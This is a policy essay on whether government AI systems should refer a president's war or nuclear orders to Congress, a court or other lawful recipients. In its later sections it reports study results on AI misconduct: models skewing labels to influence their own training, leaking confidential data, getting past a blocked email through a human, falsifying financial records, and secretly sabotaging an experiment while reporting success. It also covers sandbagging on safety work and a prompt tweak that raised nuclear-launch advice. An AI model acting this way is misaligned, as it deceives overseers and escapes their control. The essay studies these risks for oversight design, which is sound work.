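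Both documents would be more useful against a coup than against a reckless war. A president who orders troops to close the legislature is plainly trying to seize power. A president who orders a rash but lawful strike on a foreign missile base is using power that voters granted, and neither company gives its models clear grounds to refuse that order.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec may not apply to military versions of the companies' models. Anthropic limits its constitution to its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. In 2025 it introduced separate Claude Gov models for national security agencies, which it said refuse less when handling classified information. The Model Spec has no separate rules for military versions. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with some contract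 terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under NSPM-11, agencies may also customize commercial models or build their own. So the public can't tell from either company's document how a model on a classified network would respond to a president.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest commitments about military AI concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024, a framework issued alongside Biden's national security memorandum on AI prohibited agencies from using AI in ways that would remove that human. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

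In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy, with no penalty for breaking it.

Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant statement from two nuclear rivals, but it was not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to confirm that humans are in control.

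The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a firmer rule. Liang reports that the committee's defense bill, approved in June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate committee did not adopt a proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so under its bill AI could still help choose the targets in the options a president sees.

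These measures make sense as protection against a faulty machine. If an AI warning system mistook a harmless rocket for a missile attack and could launch in response, a software error might start a nuclear war. Requiring a human decision lets the president ask for a second opinion or check whether radar confirms the attack.

If the president orders a strike in a rage while the warning systems correctly show no attack, the president has still complied with the rule, because a human made the decision. The officers who authenticate the order and the crews who turn their keys then supply the human actions that Congress wanted.

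Keeping people in the launch process preserves some chance that one of them will refuse an illegal order, as General Kehler said he would have done. But the rules on AI give a commander no new grounds for refusal and nobody else to consult. They also don't require a second person to agree, so the president can still be the only human who decides.

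## Where could government AI take an objection to a leader's order?

Under current rules, a government AI has nobody to refer a president's order to. Congress could name someone, though every candidate has a serious weakness. Congress would also have to decide which orders the AI should refer.

### Five tests for a lawful recipient

A lawful recipient is a person or body that the law entitles to receive a referral and to act on it. Anyone who is supposed to hear objections to a leader's orders should pass five tests:

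1. **Legal right:** the law lets the AI tell them about the order.
2. **Independence:** the leader can't dismiss them.
3. **Security:** they have clearance for the details and a secure channel for receiving them.
4. **Speed:** they can respond before the order takes effect.
5. **Power:** they can do something about what they hear.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, includes a similar test of power in its definition of whistleblowing. The recipient must be an outside body with the "potential to rectify the wrongdoing". But the definition also requires the disclosure to reach the public record, so a secret report to a congressional committee wouldn't count. It would be closer to a safety report that the law requires an employee to file.

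Five candidates compare as follows under US law as of December 2026:

| Recipient | Legal right | Independence | Security | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional leaders | Partial | Yes | Yes | Hours | Can investigate, go public and call votes, but can't stop the order |
| Standing special court | None until Congress creates it | Yes | Yes, if it works like the FISA court | Hours or days | Could block an unlawful order if Congress allowed it |
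| Vice president and cabinet | Allowed but not required | Vice president only | Yes | Minutes or hours | Can replace a president who is unable to serve |
| Statutory officer with fixed tenure | None until Congress creates the post | Doubtful | Yes, if Congress provides it | Minutes or hours | Probably only to report |
| Foreign government or the press | No | Yes | No | Minutes or hours | Outside pressure only |

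Congressional leaders are the best existing recipients. The president can't fire them, and they already receive some of the government's most sensitive secrets. The law entitles them to certain reports from the president, but it doesn't let an AI send them its own reports about the president, and whistleblower laws protect only people, such as service members and intelligence employees. Forethought wants Congress to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to lawmakers, and a similar law could cover AI. The AI's report should go to leaders of both parties, since the president's allies might suppress it.

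A special court could do more, because Congress could let it block an unlawful order. Forethought's model is the FISA court, whose members are ordinary federal judges with life tenure. The government brings cases to that court by asking for permission to conduct surveillance. An AI can't sue, so a new court would work better if the executive likewise had to apply to it before certain orders took effect. Even then, the judges could rule only on whether an order was legal.

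O'Keefe and colleagues worry about giving one judge too much influence, because a single ruling might change the behavior of every government AI at once. They suggest panels of district judges drawn at random from around the country, and note that Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels. For military orders, someone would have to draw the panel before a crisis began.

The vice president and cabinet are well informed and can act quickly, but they can take over only if the president is unable to serve. A referral to them makes sense if the AI has evidence of incapacity, such as an order to strike the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. If a healthy president gives a rash order, they can only argue with him, and he can fire the cabinet members who do.

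An officer with fixed tenure has looked like a less promising recipient for an objection since June 29, 2026. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that day that Donald Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision probably ends job protection at other commissions that exercise executive power.

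Chief Justice John Roberts left open whether officials whose work is traditionally outside the executive branch could still be protected from firing, HR Dive reports, and on the same day the Court limited Trump's power to fire Federal Reserve governors. But commanding the armed forces is a core executive function, so an officer who could hold up a military order would probably not have that protection.

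Congress could instead choose an official of its own to hear the AI's objections, such as the comptroller general, whom the president can't fire. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. So an official the president can't fire probably can't block an order. The official could still pass a report to Congress, though the AI could send it there directly.

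Foreign governments and the press are unsuitable places to take an objection because the law forbids the disclosure, and officials who give either of them classified war plans can go to prison. A leak may still be morally right. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls unauthorized disclosure "political vigilantism" but thinks it can be justified if the leaker is careful and the public ought to know the information. Boot, in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, denies that anyone has a right to leak secrets and prefers to let leakers argue in court that they had a good enough reason.

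Both have in mind a person who decides to break the law in a particular case and may have to answer for it. A designer who built leaking into a government AI would make lawbreaking a standing policy, and the AI could not answer for it in court. Leaking to a foreign government would be especially bad, because a warning to the target could get American troops killed or persuade the target to attack first.

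### Law-following AI

The AI also needs a test for deciding which orders to refer. The best-developed candidate is illegality. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal methods to carry out legal ones.

They contrast this with the "bad man" described by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe for him. An AI built on that model would weigh the likely consequences for the person it serves. It would therefore have little reason not to break the law for a president, who has broad immunity for official acts and can pardon subordinates.

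Punishing people afterward is also harder once AI does their work. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, but the civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", so in some states he might have nobody to sue. According to the Lawfare proceedings, few scholars at the Cambridge workshop on the subject disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

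The designers would have to choose which laws the AI must obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think that requiring it to obey every law might be too burdensome, and that avoiding murder matters much more than avoiding jaywalking. For orders to use force, the important choice is whether to include the laws on who may start a war.

An AI planning air strikes on Iran in July 2026 would have had no objection under the law of war if the targets were military and the expected civilian deaths were low. If its grounds for objection had included the War Powers Resolution, it might have had to object to the entire campaign, which had passed the 60-day limit without approval from Congress. It would also have had to decide whether to believe the administration's claim that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities.

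Some laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, so those laws may not cover conduct that becomes harmful only at the speed or scale of AI. Many crimes require intent, and it is unclear how that applies to software.

### Whose reading of the law?

O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI predict how a court would rule, to keep it from acting on an eccentric reading of the law. The AI would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Federal judges already make a similar prediction when they have to apply unsettled state law: an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule.

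Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggests a variant in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, in which the AI predicts how the Supreme Court would rule if the justices were acting in good faith. Without that condition, an AI that expected the justices to back a coup would help carry it out. The host, Daniel Filan, thought "good faith" was hard to define. Davidson replied that AI can work with fuzzy standards, as people do.

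Predicting how courts would rule works poorly for war powers, because judges usually dismiss these cases without deciding the legal question. If the AI treated a dismissal as a win for the president, it would approve almost any war. Its designers could instead have it predict how judges would rule if they had to decide, but there are so few modern precedents that the AI would again be relying largely on its own opinion.

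The president's lawyers will also nearly always have an argument that the order is legal. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, says that courts have decided so few national security cases that few things in the field are definitely illegal. The author imagines the Pentagon placing autonomous drones around the world, with orders to kill a country's leader whenever the software judges that this would serve American interests. The author thinks this should be illegal but that government lawyers could make a plausible case that it is legal, and that giving the drones nuclear weapons would not change the legal position.

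A clear statute would help, but presidents sometimes claim that the Constitution lets them ignore one. Price (2020) writes in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation* that executive officials routinely authorize staff to break laws on the basis of debatable constitutional arguments. Sneed reports in *Trump's DOJ tells Trump he can hold onto government docs* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The office could also declare a law on nuclear first use unconstitutional.

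According to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, the president has the final say on the law within the executive branch, but nearly every administration since Gerald Ford's has accepted that the president's lawyers should not automatically approve what the president wants. An AI that had to accept the lawyers' opinion would depend on that custom surviving.

The designers therefore have to decide how weak a legal argument must be before the AI objects. If the AI objects only to orders with no plausible legal defense, it will object to an order to massacre a village but to little else. If it objects whenever it thinks the president's lawyers are probably wrong, it will put its own judgment above theirs.

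One solution is for the AI to refer an order to lawmakers if its legality is seriously in dispute, and refuse it only if it is manifestly unlawful. The threshold for referring can be lower because a mistaken referral might take up only some of a lawmaker's time, provided the AI keeps working while it waits, whereas a mistaken refusal could lose a battle. O'Keefe and colleagues also think an AI should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal, partly because it is hard to predict how the law will apply.

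### Orders that are lawful but reckless

Suppose Congress has authorized a war, and the president orders an attack on a remote enemy airfield where technicians from a nuclear-armed ally of the enemy are working. A law-following AI would help plan the attack, however likely it was to bring the ally into the war. A lower threshold for legal doubt wouldn't change this, because the order is clearly legal.

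Designers could tell the AI to refer reckless orders as well, but then it would be judging foreign policy. It would be better for Congress to list types of orders that the AI must refer, even if they seem lawful and wise. The list might include any first use of nuclear weapons and any attack likely to kill a nuclear power's personnel. The AI would only have to recognize the type of order. H.R. 8902, the bill on notifying Congress of nuclear orders, takes this approach with the defense secretary.

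The former CIA lawyer also prefers procedural limits to limits that depend on existing law. The essay's main proposal is to let AI companies review new military uses and withdraw their products from bad ones. A list written by Congress would have more democratic legitimacy, but it would still have gaps, and a president could try to avoid it by splitting one large operation into several small orders.

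### Proposals for a channel

Forethought proposes automatic flagging to a court or committee, which would mean nobody has to risk a career by speaking up. AI systems could also search other AI systems' records much faster than human overseers could. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that AI should alert independent outsiders if someone asks it to help with a coup.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* calls for checks on whether reports are true and safeguards against people gaming the system. Those checks would take time, and even an accurate report would only inform its recipients.

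In an AI version of Maurer's safe harbor, the AI would first object through the normal chain of command and report the order to the leaders of the armed services committees only if the president persisted. The best argument for this is that it treats the president fairly. The AI couldn't veto his order, he could correct a mistake or provide missing facts, and if he didn't, the report would go to other elected politicians.

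But a safe harbor protects people from punishment, and an AI has no career or pension to lose, so the law would have to protect the company that built the AI and the officials who configured it. It would also have to stop the administration from retraining the AI not to report objections. Maurer's proposal covers only officers who understand the full context of an order, and the same rule should apply to AI, so that a model given only a list of coordinates doesn't report a president to Congress.

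If an order required a second person's consent in advance, the AI would not need to refer an objection to anyone, because it would only check that the approval was genuine. Software could make this check every time, unlike the South Korean troops who acted on a martial law decree without the required signatures.

Requiring a second official's consent is also the only one of these proposals that could stop a lawful but reckless order, since that official could refuse for any reason. Choosing the official is difficult, because the president could fire a defense secretary who refused. A congressional leader would be protected from firing, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that gave Congress a direct role in executive decisions.

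That leaves the vice president, who is elected, belongs to the executive branch and can't be fired by the president. Presidents choose their running mates, though, so the vice president may be reluctant to refuse. Opponents would also argue that no law can make a commander in chief ask anyone's permission.

### The case for declining and going no further

The opposing view is that an AI should never take an objection past an elected leader. It should carry out the order or, at most, decline openly. Maurer favors a safe harbor, but he describes a norm of civil-military relations that supports this view. Under the norm, unelected officers stay subordinate to elected officials even when those officials have poor judgment, and do not hold them accountable for bad or even illegal decisions.

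If this applies to a general with decades of experience and an oath to the Constitution, it should apply even more to software from a private company. Voters can punish a president for a disastrous war, but they can't vote out an AI model. Thousands of copies of a model could also make the same mistake on the same day, while a general's bad judgment is usually his own.

An AI can openly decline an order without violating this norm. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Claude as a "conscientious objector" that can refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic. A conscientious objector refuses to fight but doesn't try to stop the war. The president can still give the task to someone else and remains responsible for the result.

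This is a strong argument against an AI choosing its own recipient or reporting a president because it dislikes his policy. It is much weaker against a report required by Congress, since elected lawmakers would have chosen who receives the report and which types of order it covers. Maurer's norm also requires officers and civilians to obey the law.

An open refusal also does little good unless someone other than the leader hears about it. If AI has replaced most of the staff, the leader could switch to a more obedient model without telling anyone. So even people who think AI should only refuse, and do nothing further, should want Congress to have a record of its refusals.

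### One order on three clocks

Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed country without authorization from Congress. The president tells Strategic Command to prepare a nuclear first strike on an underground missile base, and a government AI helps write the plan. Suppose also that Congress has created a special court and required the AI to refer any order for first use to it. The value of these safeguards depends on when the president wants to launch.

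If the president orders a launch because he says the enemy is about to fire, there may be only ten minutes to object. The AI could send a report almost at once, but a congressional leader would have to find a secure line, understand the report and reach the president, and even then couldn't stop the launch. Judges could not hear from both sides in time, and the vice president would struggle to get eight department heads to sign a declaration that the president was unable to serve. A statutory officer might be reachable in time but could only pass on the message.

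Consent might still work if the vice president or a designated deputy were already on the emergency call. The AI could also tell everyone on the call that the satellites and radar showed no launch. This advice would go through the chain of communication and might help the commander of Strategic Command decide whether to question the order.

With forty-eight hours, congressional leaders from both parties could read the report that day. They could demand a briefing, press the president to wait and threaten hearings, but realistically could not pass a law over his veto.

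The special court would now be useful if its judges already had clearances and a secure place to meet. Government lawyers could defend the order, and a lawyer appointed in advance could argue against it. The judges might rule that the president needed approval from Congress, but they could not block the strike just because it was reckless. The vice president and cabinet could meet and take over if the president seemed delusional. If the law required the vice president's consent, he or she would have time to get a second opinion on the intelligence.

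With three weeks, all the lawful recipients could respond, and the Supreme Court might have time to review the special court's decision. Congress would still be slow. Under the War Powers Resolution's timetable, a concurrent resolution to end the fighting could take 18 days in one chamber and then another 18 in the other. Congressional leaders could choose to move faster, but the president might ignore the result, as Trump did in June 2026.

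If the vice president and cabinet had removed the president from command at the start and he had contested it, Congress would probably still be within the 21 days it has to decide. The vice president would be in charge in the meantime. A statutory officer could help congressional committees investigate, but the committees could also question the planners directly.

Taking the objection to a foreign government or the press would be illegal on all three timescales. The best excuse for doing so is that nobody else can act, and this excuse gets weaker the more time those who can lawfully receive the objection have to act on it.

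### Why the law must come first

Congress could not set up any of this within ten minutes or 48 hours. Before a crisis, someone has to choose the judges and deputies, issue clearances, and install and test secure lines. The law must also already give the judges and deputies the right to receive the AI's report. Otherwise the AI's message would be an unauthorized disclosure, and officers would not know whether to wait for a reply.

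The channel would need to be set up by statute, which is harder to remove than a Pentagon policy. A president could cancel a policy as easily as Trump rescinded Joe Biden's memorandum on national security AI. Forethought suggests adding rules for government AI to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. Congress could also refuse to fund military AI that lacked the channel. The president's lawyers might call the law unconstitutional, but it would be much better to have that argument in peacetime.

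Maurer gives another reason for legislation. Officers who defy a president because of their profession's values can look self-serving or partisan. An AI that relied only on its developer's principles would have the same problem, and critics would say that a company was overruling the president. If Congress had specified which orders to escalate and to whom, the AI would be carrying out the law.

Davidson told AXRP that automating the military will build in some answer about whom the military supports in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody chooses it. Leaving the question open would therefore not keep AI neutral. He and Filan also worried about making the existing legal order too rigid, since the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Congress can at least amend a statute if the channel works badly.

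The leader should know about the channel, because a secret check like James Schlesinger's in 1974 can't deter anyone. A president who knew that an order for first use would reach congressional leaders could consult them beforehand and share any secret intelligence that justified the order. If he thought the law was wrong, he could challenge it in court or ask Congress to repeal it.

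## What could go wrong with a channel above the leader?

A channel for reporting a president's orders could leak, break down or raise false alarms, and even a reliable one would change who has influence over a war. There are five main objections to building such a channel, and their seriousness depends partly on how well an AI can tell a bad order from a good one.

### Influence for unelected software

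If an AI model judges which orders look wrong, the unelected company that trained it helps determine which orders Congress hears about.

A list from Congress of which orders to report would reduce this problem, but the AI would still have to decide which orders fit the list, and its answer might depend on what it expected to happen next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, and asked them to label its behavior as compliant or non-compliant (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). The right answer was always "non-compliant". When the prompt added that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts, its error rate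 was 16.7 percent.

The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, both of which Claude models tend to object to. Other companies' models made far fewer errors, but they might do worse on other subjects. A model deciding whether a strike counts as first use could skew its answer in the same way, either to bring an order to Congress's attention or to keep Congress from learning of it.

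Precise instructions help reduce errors. When the researchers defined non-compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7 percent, though it gave no valid label in about three-quarters of cases, mostly because it refused to give one. Congress would therefore do better to list "any first use of nuclear weapons" than "any order that threatens the Constitution".

AI also influences leaders without any such channel. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says militaries already use it for "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists", according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A president can see and dispute a written referral sent through a channel more easily than bias in an AI's briefing.

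### Doubts about retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that the United States would fire back. They might be more willing to attack if they thought an AI could delay the order, or that cutting the AI's link to Congress would block a launch. The witnesses at the 2017 Senate hearing worried about side effects like these. "When we come up with fixes, we create other problems," General Kehler warned, as quoted in The Cipher Brief.

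The best reply is to confine the channel to first use. If warning systems had confirmed an attack, the AI would send no referral and the order would go through as it does now. For first use, the law could let the order proceed whenever the link was down, so an enemy would gain nothing by jamming the link.

A channel confined in this way would not help if a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and the AI relied on the same faulty warning. The president would believe he was retaliating, and the AI would classify the order as retaliation too. The channel could also weaken the threat of American first use, which some allies count on to deter a conventional invasion. A report to congressional leaders would weaken that threat only slightly, since the president could still go ahead, but a court with the power to block the order would weaken it more.

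### Enemies and rivals in the channel

A foreign intelligence service would badly want to monitor a channel that carries notice of American first strikes. A few hours' warning might persuade its government to strike first. An enemy could also plant false intelligence to trigger a referral and distract Washington during a crisis.

Domestic rivals could misuse the channel too. An official who opposed a war might word a routine order to trigger a referral, then leak that even the AI had objected. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting channels inside AI companies, warns that bad actors could mislead reviewers with fabricated evidence or use reports to damage colleagues' careers.

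Designers can make these attacks harder. The AI could respond only to orders that the command system had authenticated. Its message could give just the type of order and the time, and recipients would have to visit a secure room for the details. It could send dummy messages of the same length every hour, so that an eavesdropper who couldn't break the encryption would not notice a real one. Leaders of both parties would receive each report together, making it harder for either party to use it alone.

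Somebody might still leak, a risk administrations already accept when they brief congressional leaders before an attack, as Marco Rubio did before the strikes on Iran. But a president chooses what to include in a briefing and when to give it, and an automatic report would take away that choice.

### A leader who removes the check

The president directs the agencies that configure government AI. He could have them retrain the model, buy a different one or give the work to a few loyal officers.

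An official might be able to change how an AI judges orders without retraining it, by adding a line to its prompt that looks like a formatting rule. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a nuclear-armed country that was already beating an opponent without nuclear weapons. The model recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs. The rate rose to 93 percent when the prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, which was already the language of the prompt. It was 37 percent when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

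A president could also bypass most of the AI systems. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a coup might succeed with only 10 percent of AI systems secretly loyal to its leader, if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. A president who wants a nuclear launch can call the command center without involving an AI.

A statute can make it hard to remove the channel secretly, even though it can't make removal impossible. Congress could require notice of every change to the model or its instructions, and have its own auditors test the configured system. The hourly dummy messages would also help, because congressional leaders would notice if they stopped. A president could still disable the channel an hour before giving the order, but this would alert the people he wanted to keep uninformed.

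### Rivals without a check

China and Russia are unlikely to build AI that reports their leaders' orders to anyone. Their systems may act faster than American ones if they simply obey. Forethought takes this worry seriously: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

A referral can meet that standard if the AI keeps working while it waits for an answer. Speed matters most when missiles are in the air or troops are under fire, and the list of reportable orders could exclude those cases. The objection is stronger against a rule that holds an order for two days while judges consider it. A rival that knew about the hold could use the time to move its forces.

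A leader also probably gains little from AI that never questions him, because it would help him carry out a disastrous attack as efficiently as a sensible one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Early studies of now-obsolete models gave reasons to distrust AI judgment about war. In 2024, one group of researchers found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly. Another found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

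In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

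At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulated crises, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

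GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A president's most dangerous orders may well come with a deadline, so testers should include deadlines.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. In its game about a border dispute, the models found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models' dispositions, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the result.

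*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) also shows that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame. This is only partly reassuring, because if instructions can make a model more cautious, they can also make it less cautious, and the president's staff would write many of them.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

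Their inconsistency is a bigger problem for referrals. The five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An AI that inconsistent might report an order one day and let the same order through the next. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether generals would be more consistent.

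Legal judgment seems better, at least in the strongest models. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent for complying with the law, while a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 31 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, and proportionality is also what lawyers would most likely dispute about a nuclear strike. An older test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), found that all three models tested targeted civilian objects in some simulations.

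A model's willingness to refuse is a poor guide to its legal judgment. *WARBENCH* found that refusing military requests and obeying the law were largely separate behaviors. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) measured how often models refuse questions that are valid under military doctrine, and found that ordinary terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. An AI that escalated orders because they contained such words would send Congress many routine ones.

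Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use language-model wargames to guide crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games to find weaknesses in the models. That seems right for referrals too, because poor performance in a game gives designers a reason for caution, but good performance doesn't show that a model would handle a real order well.

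### When AI agents report wrongdoing

Other researchers have tested what AI agents do when they discover misconduct at work. In an informal test from May 2025, a second model searched the logs for attempts to contact government agencies or the media. The programmer Simon Willison reran the test.

In a more detailed 2026 test by Lynch and colleagues, the AI worked as an assistant at a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety claim. The AI found evidence against the claim, and management told it to drop the matter. The researchers counted how often it sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

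This happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in three of its 20 runs, six other models did it once each, and six never did. The count excludes attempts to work through a human. In one run, the company's system blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The model then gave evidence to a nervous junior researcher, told her which channels she could use and drafted her post.

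Models also helped hide wrongdoing. In a second scenario, a startup founder wanted to conceal a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors while he was away. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, found that most of the 16 models they tested chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. In these scenarios, models helped with a cover-up more often than they exposed one.

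Neither study gives a rate of false reports. The company in the first scenario really was misleading the public, so reporting it was not a false alarm. To measure false reports, researchers would need many innocent situations that look suspicious. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes one in which an AI notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. The AI checks the history, learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better cases replaced the old ones, and reports nothing. The essay calls for tests of this skill but leaves open whether anyone can define a correct answer. It also quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 blew the whistle only in scenarios where an organization was deliberately hiding serious harm, which is encouraging but isn't an error rate.

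Neither the war games nor the workplace tests measure how an AI would respond to a real superior's order when classified facts are involved. In the war games, the model leads a country or advises its leader. In the workplace tests, it serves a company and usually has the documents it needs to see what is wrong. But a government AI might see a strike order without the secret intelligence that justified it. Asking for more information would often be the best first response to such an order, and Jensen and colleagues didn't give their models that option.

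### How many referrals would be justified?

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 orders from a president, one of which is gravely wrong. The AI refers 90 percent of gravely wrong orders to the channel above the president, but it also refers 1 percent of the rest. On average, it will make 0.9 justified referrals and about 10 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its referrals will be justified.

These numbers are illustrative, but the problem will arise whenever bad orders are rare. If one order in 10,000 were gravely wrong, fewer than 1 percent of referrals would be justified. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent may be optimistic for models that often change their answers when someone repeats the question.

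A committee leader who had investigated eleven referrals and found nothing would probably read the twelfth less carefully, and the president's staff could cite the earlier mistakes as a reason to ignore it. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Referrals would likely bunch together in a crisis, when leaders give more unusual orders, and that would make the overload worse.

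The lack of a referral could also mislead people. An officer with doubts about an order might take it as a sign that the order was fine, even though the AI in this example misses one gravely wrong order in ten.

A narrower trigger would help a lot. Suppose Congress lists a few types of order, such as first use of nuclear weapons, and 20 of the 1,000 orders fit the list. The AI recognizes them perfectly and judges only those 20, with the same error rates as before:

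| What the AI judges | Justified referrals | False referrals | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 orders | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| All 1,000 orders, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Only the 20 listed orders, including the gravely wrong one | 0.9 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Only the 20 listed orders, with a 50% chance that the gravely wrong one is among them | 0.45 | 0.2 | 70% |

With a narrow list, shown in the last row, most referrals are still justified, but the AI catches fewer than half of the gravely wrong orders.

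Congress could instead require the AI to report every listed order without judging it. Committee leaders would then receive 20 reports, only one of them about a gravely wrong order. That share is lower than one in twelve, but none of these reports would be a false alarm or an accusation, because the law would require a report on every listed order. The AI would still need to recognize the listed types very accurately. If it mistook even 1 percent of the other 980 orders for listed ones, it would send about ten unnecessary reports.

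If the AI does judge orders, having it object to the president first, as under Maurer's safe harbor, would filter out some mistakes. The AI could also consider each order several times and report it only if most of its answers agreed. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating questions when testing models, because a single run can mislead. Repetition removes random errors, but a model that misunderstands the law of war will probably make the same mistake every time.

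### Open objection and hidden resistance

An AI whose objections fail might resist in secret. Lynch and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a fictional experiment that would alter another AI model. In the scenario, Gemini had already objected twice, and the project's leader had restricted its right to post messages and told it the decision was final. Gemini then replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

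Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models never hid their interference in 200 total runs, though most openly blocked or changed the experiment in some. Gemini often noted that the situation might be a test, so it may behave differently in real work. The researchers developed the scenario largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these counts don't show which models are worst overall. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without saying so.

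A government AI that secretly resists in this way is slow-rolling its orders. If it instead openly declines to plan a strike, the president knows it has refused and can correct a misunderstanding, drop the idea or give the work to someone else. A committee or court can later decide whether the AI was right, and auditors can count its objections and learn how often it makes mistakes.

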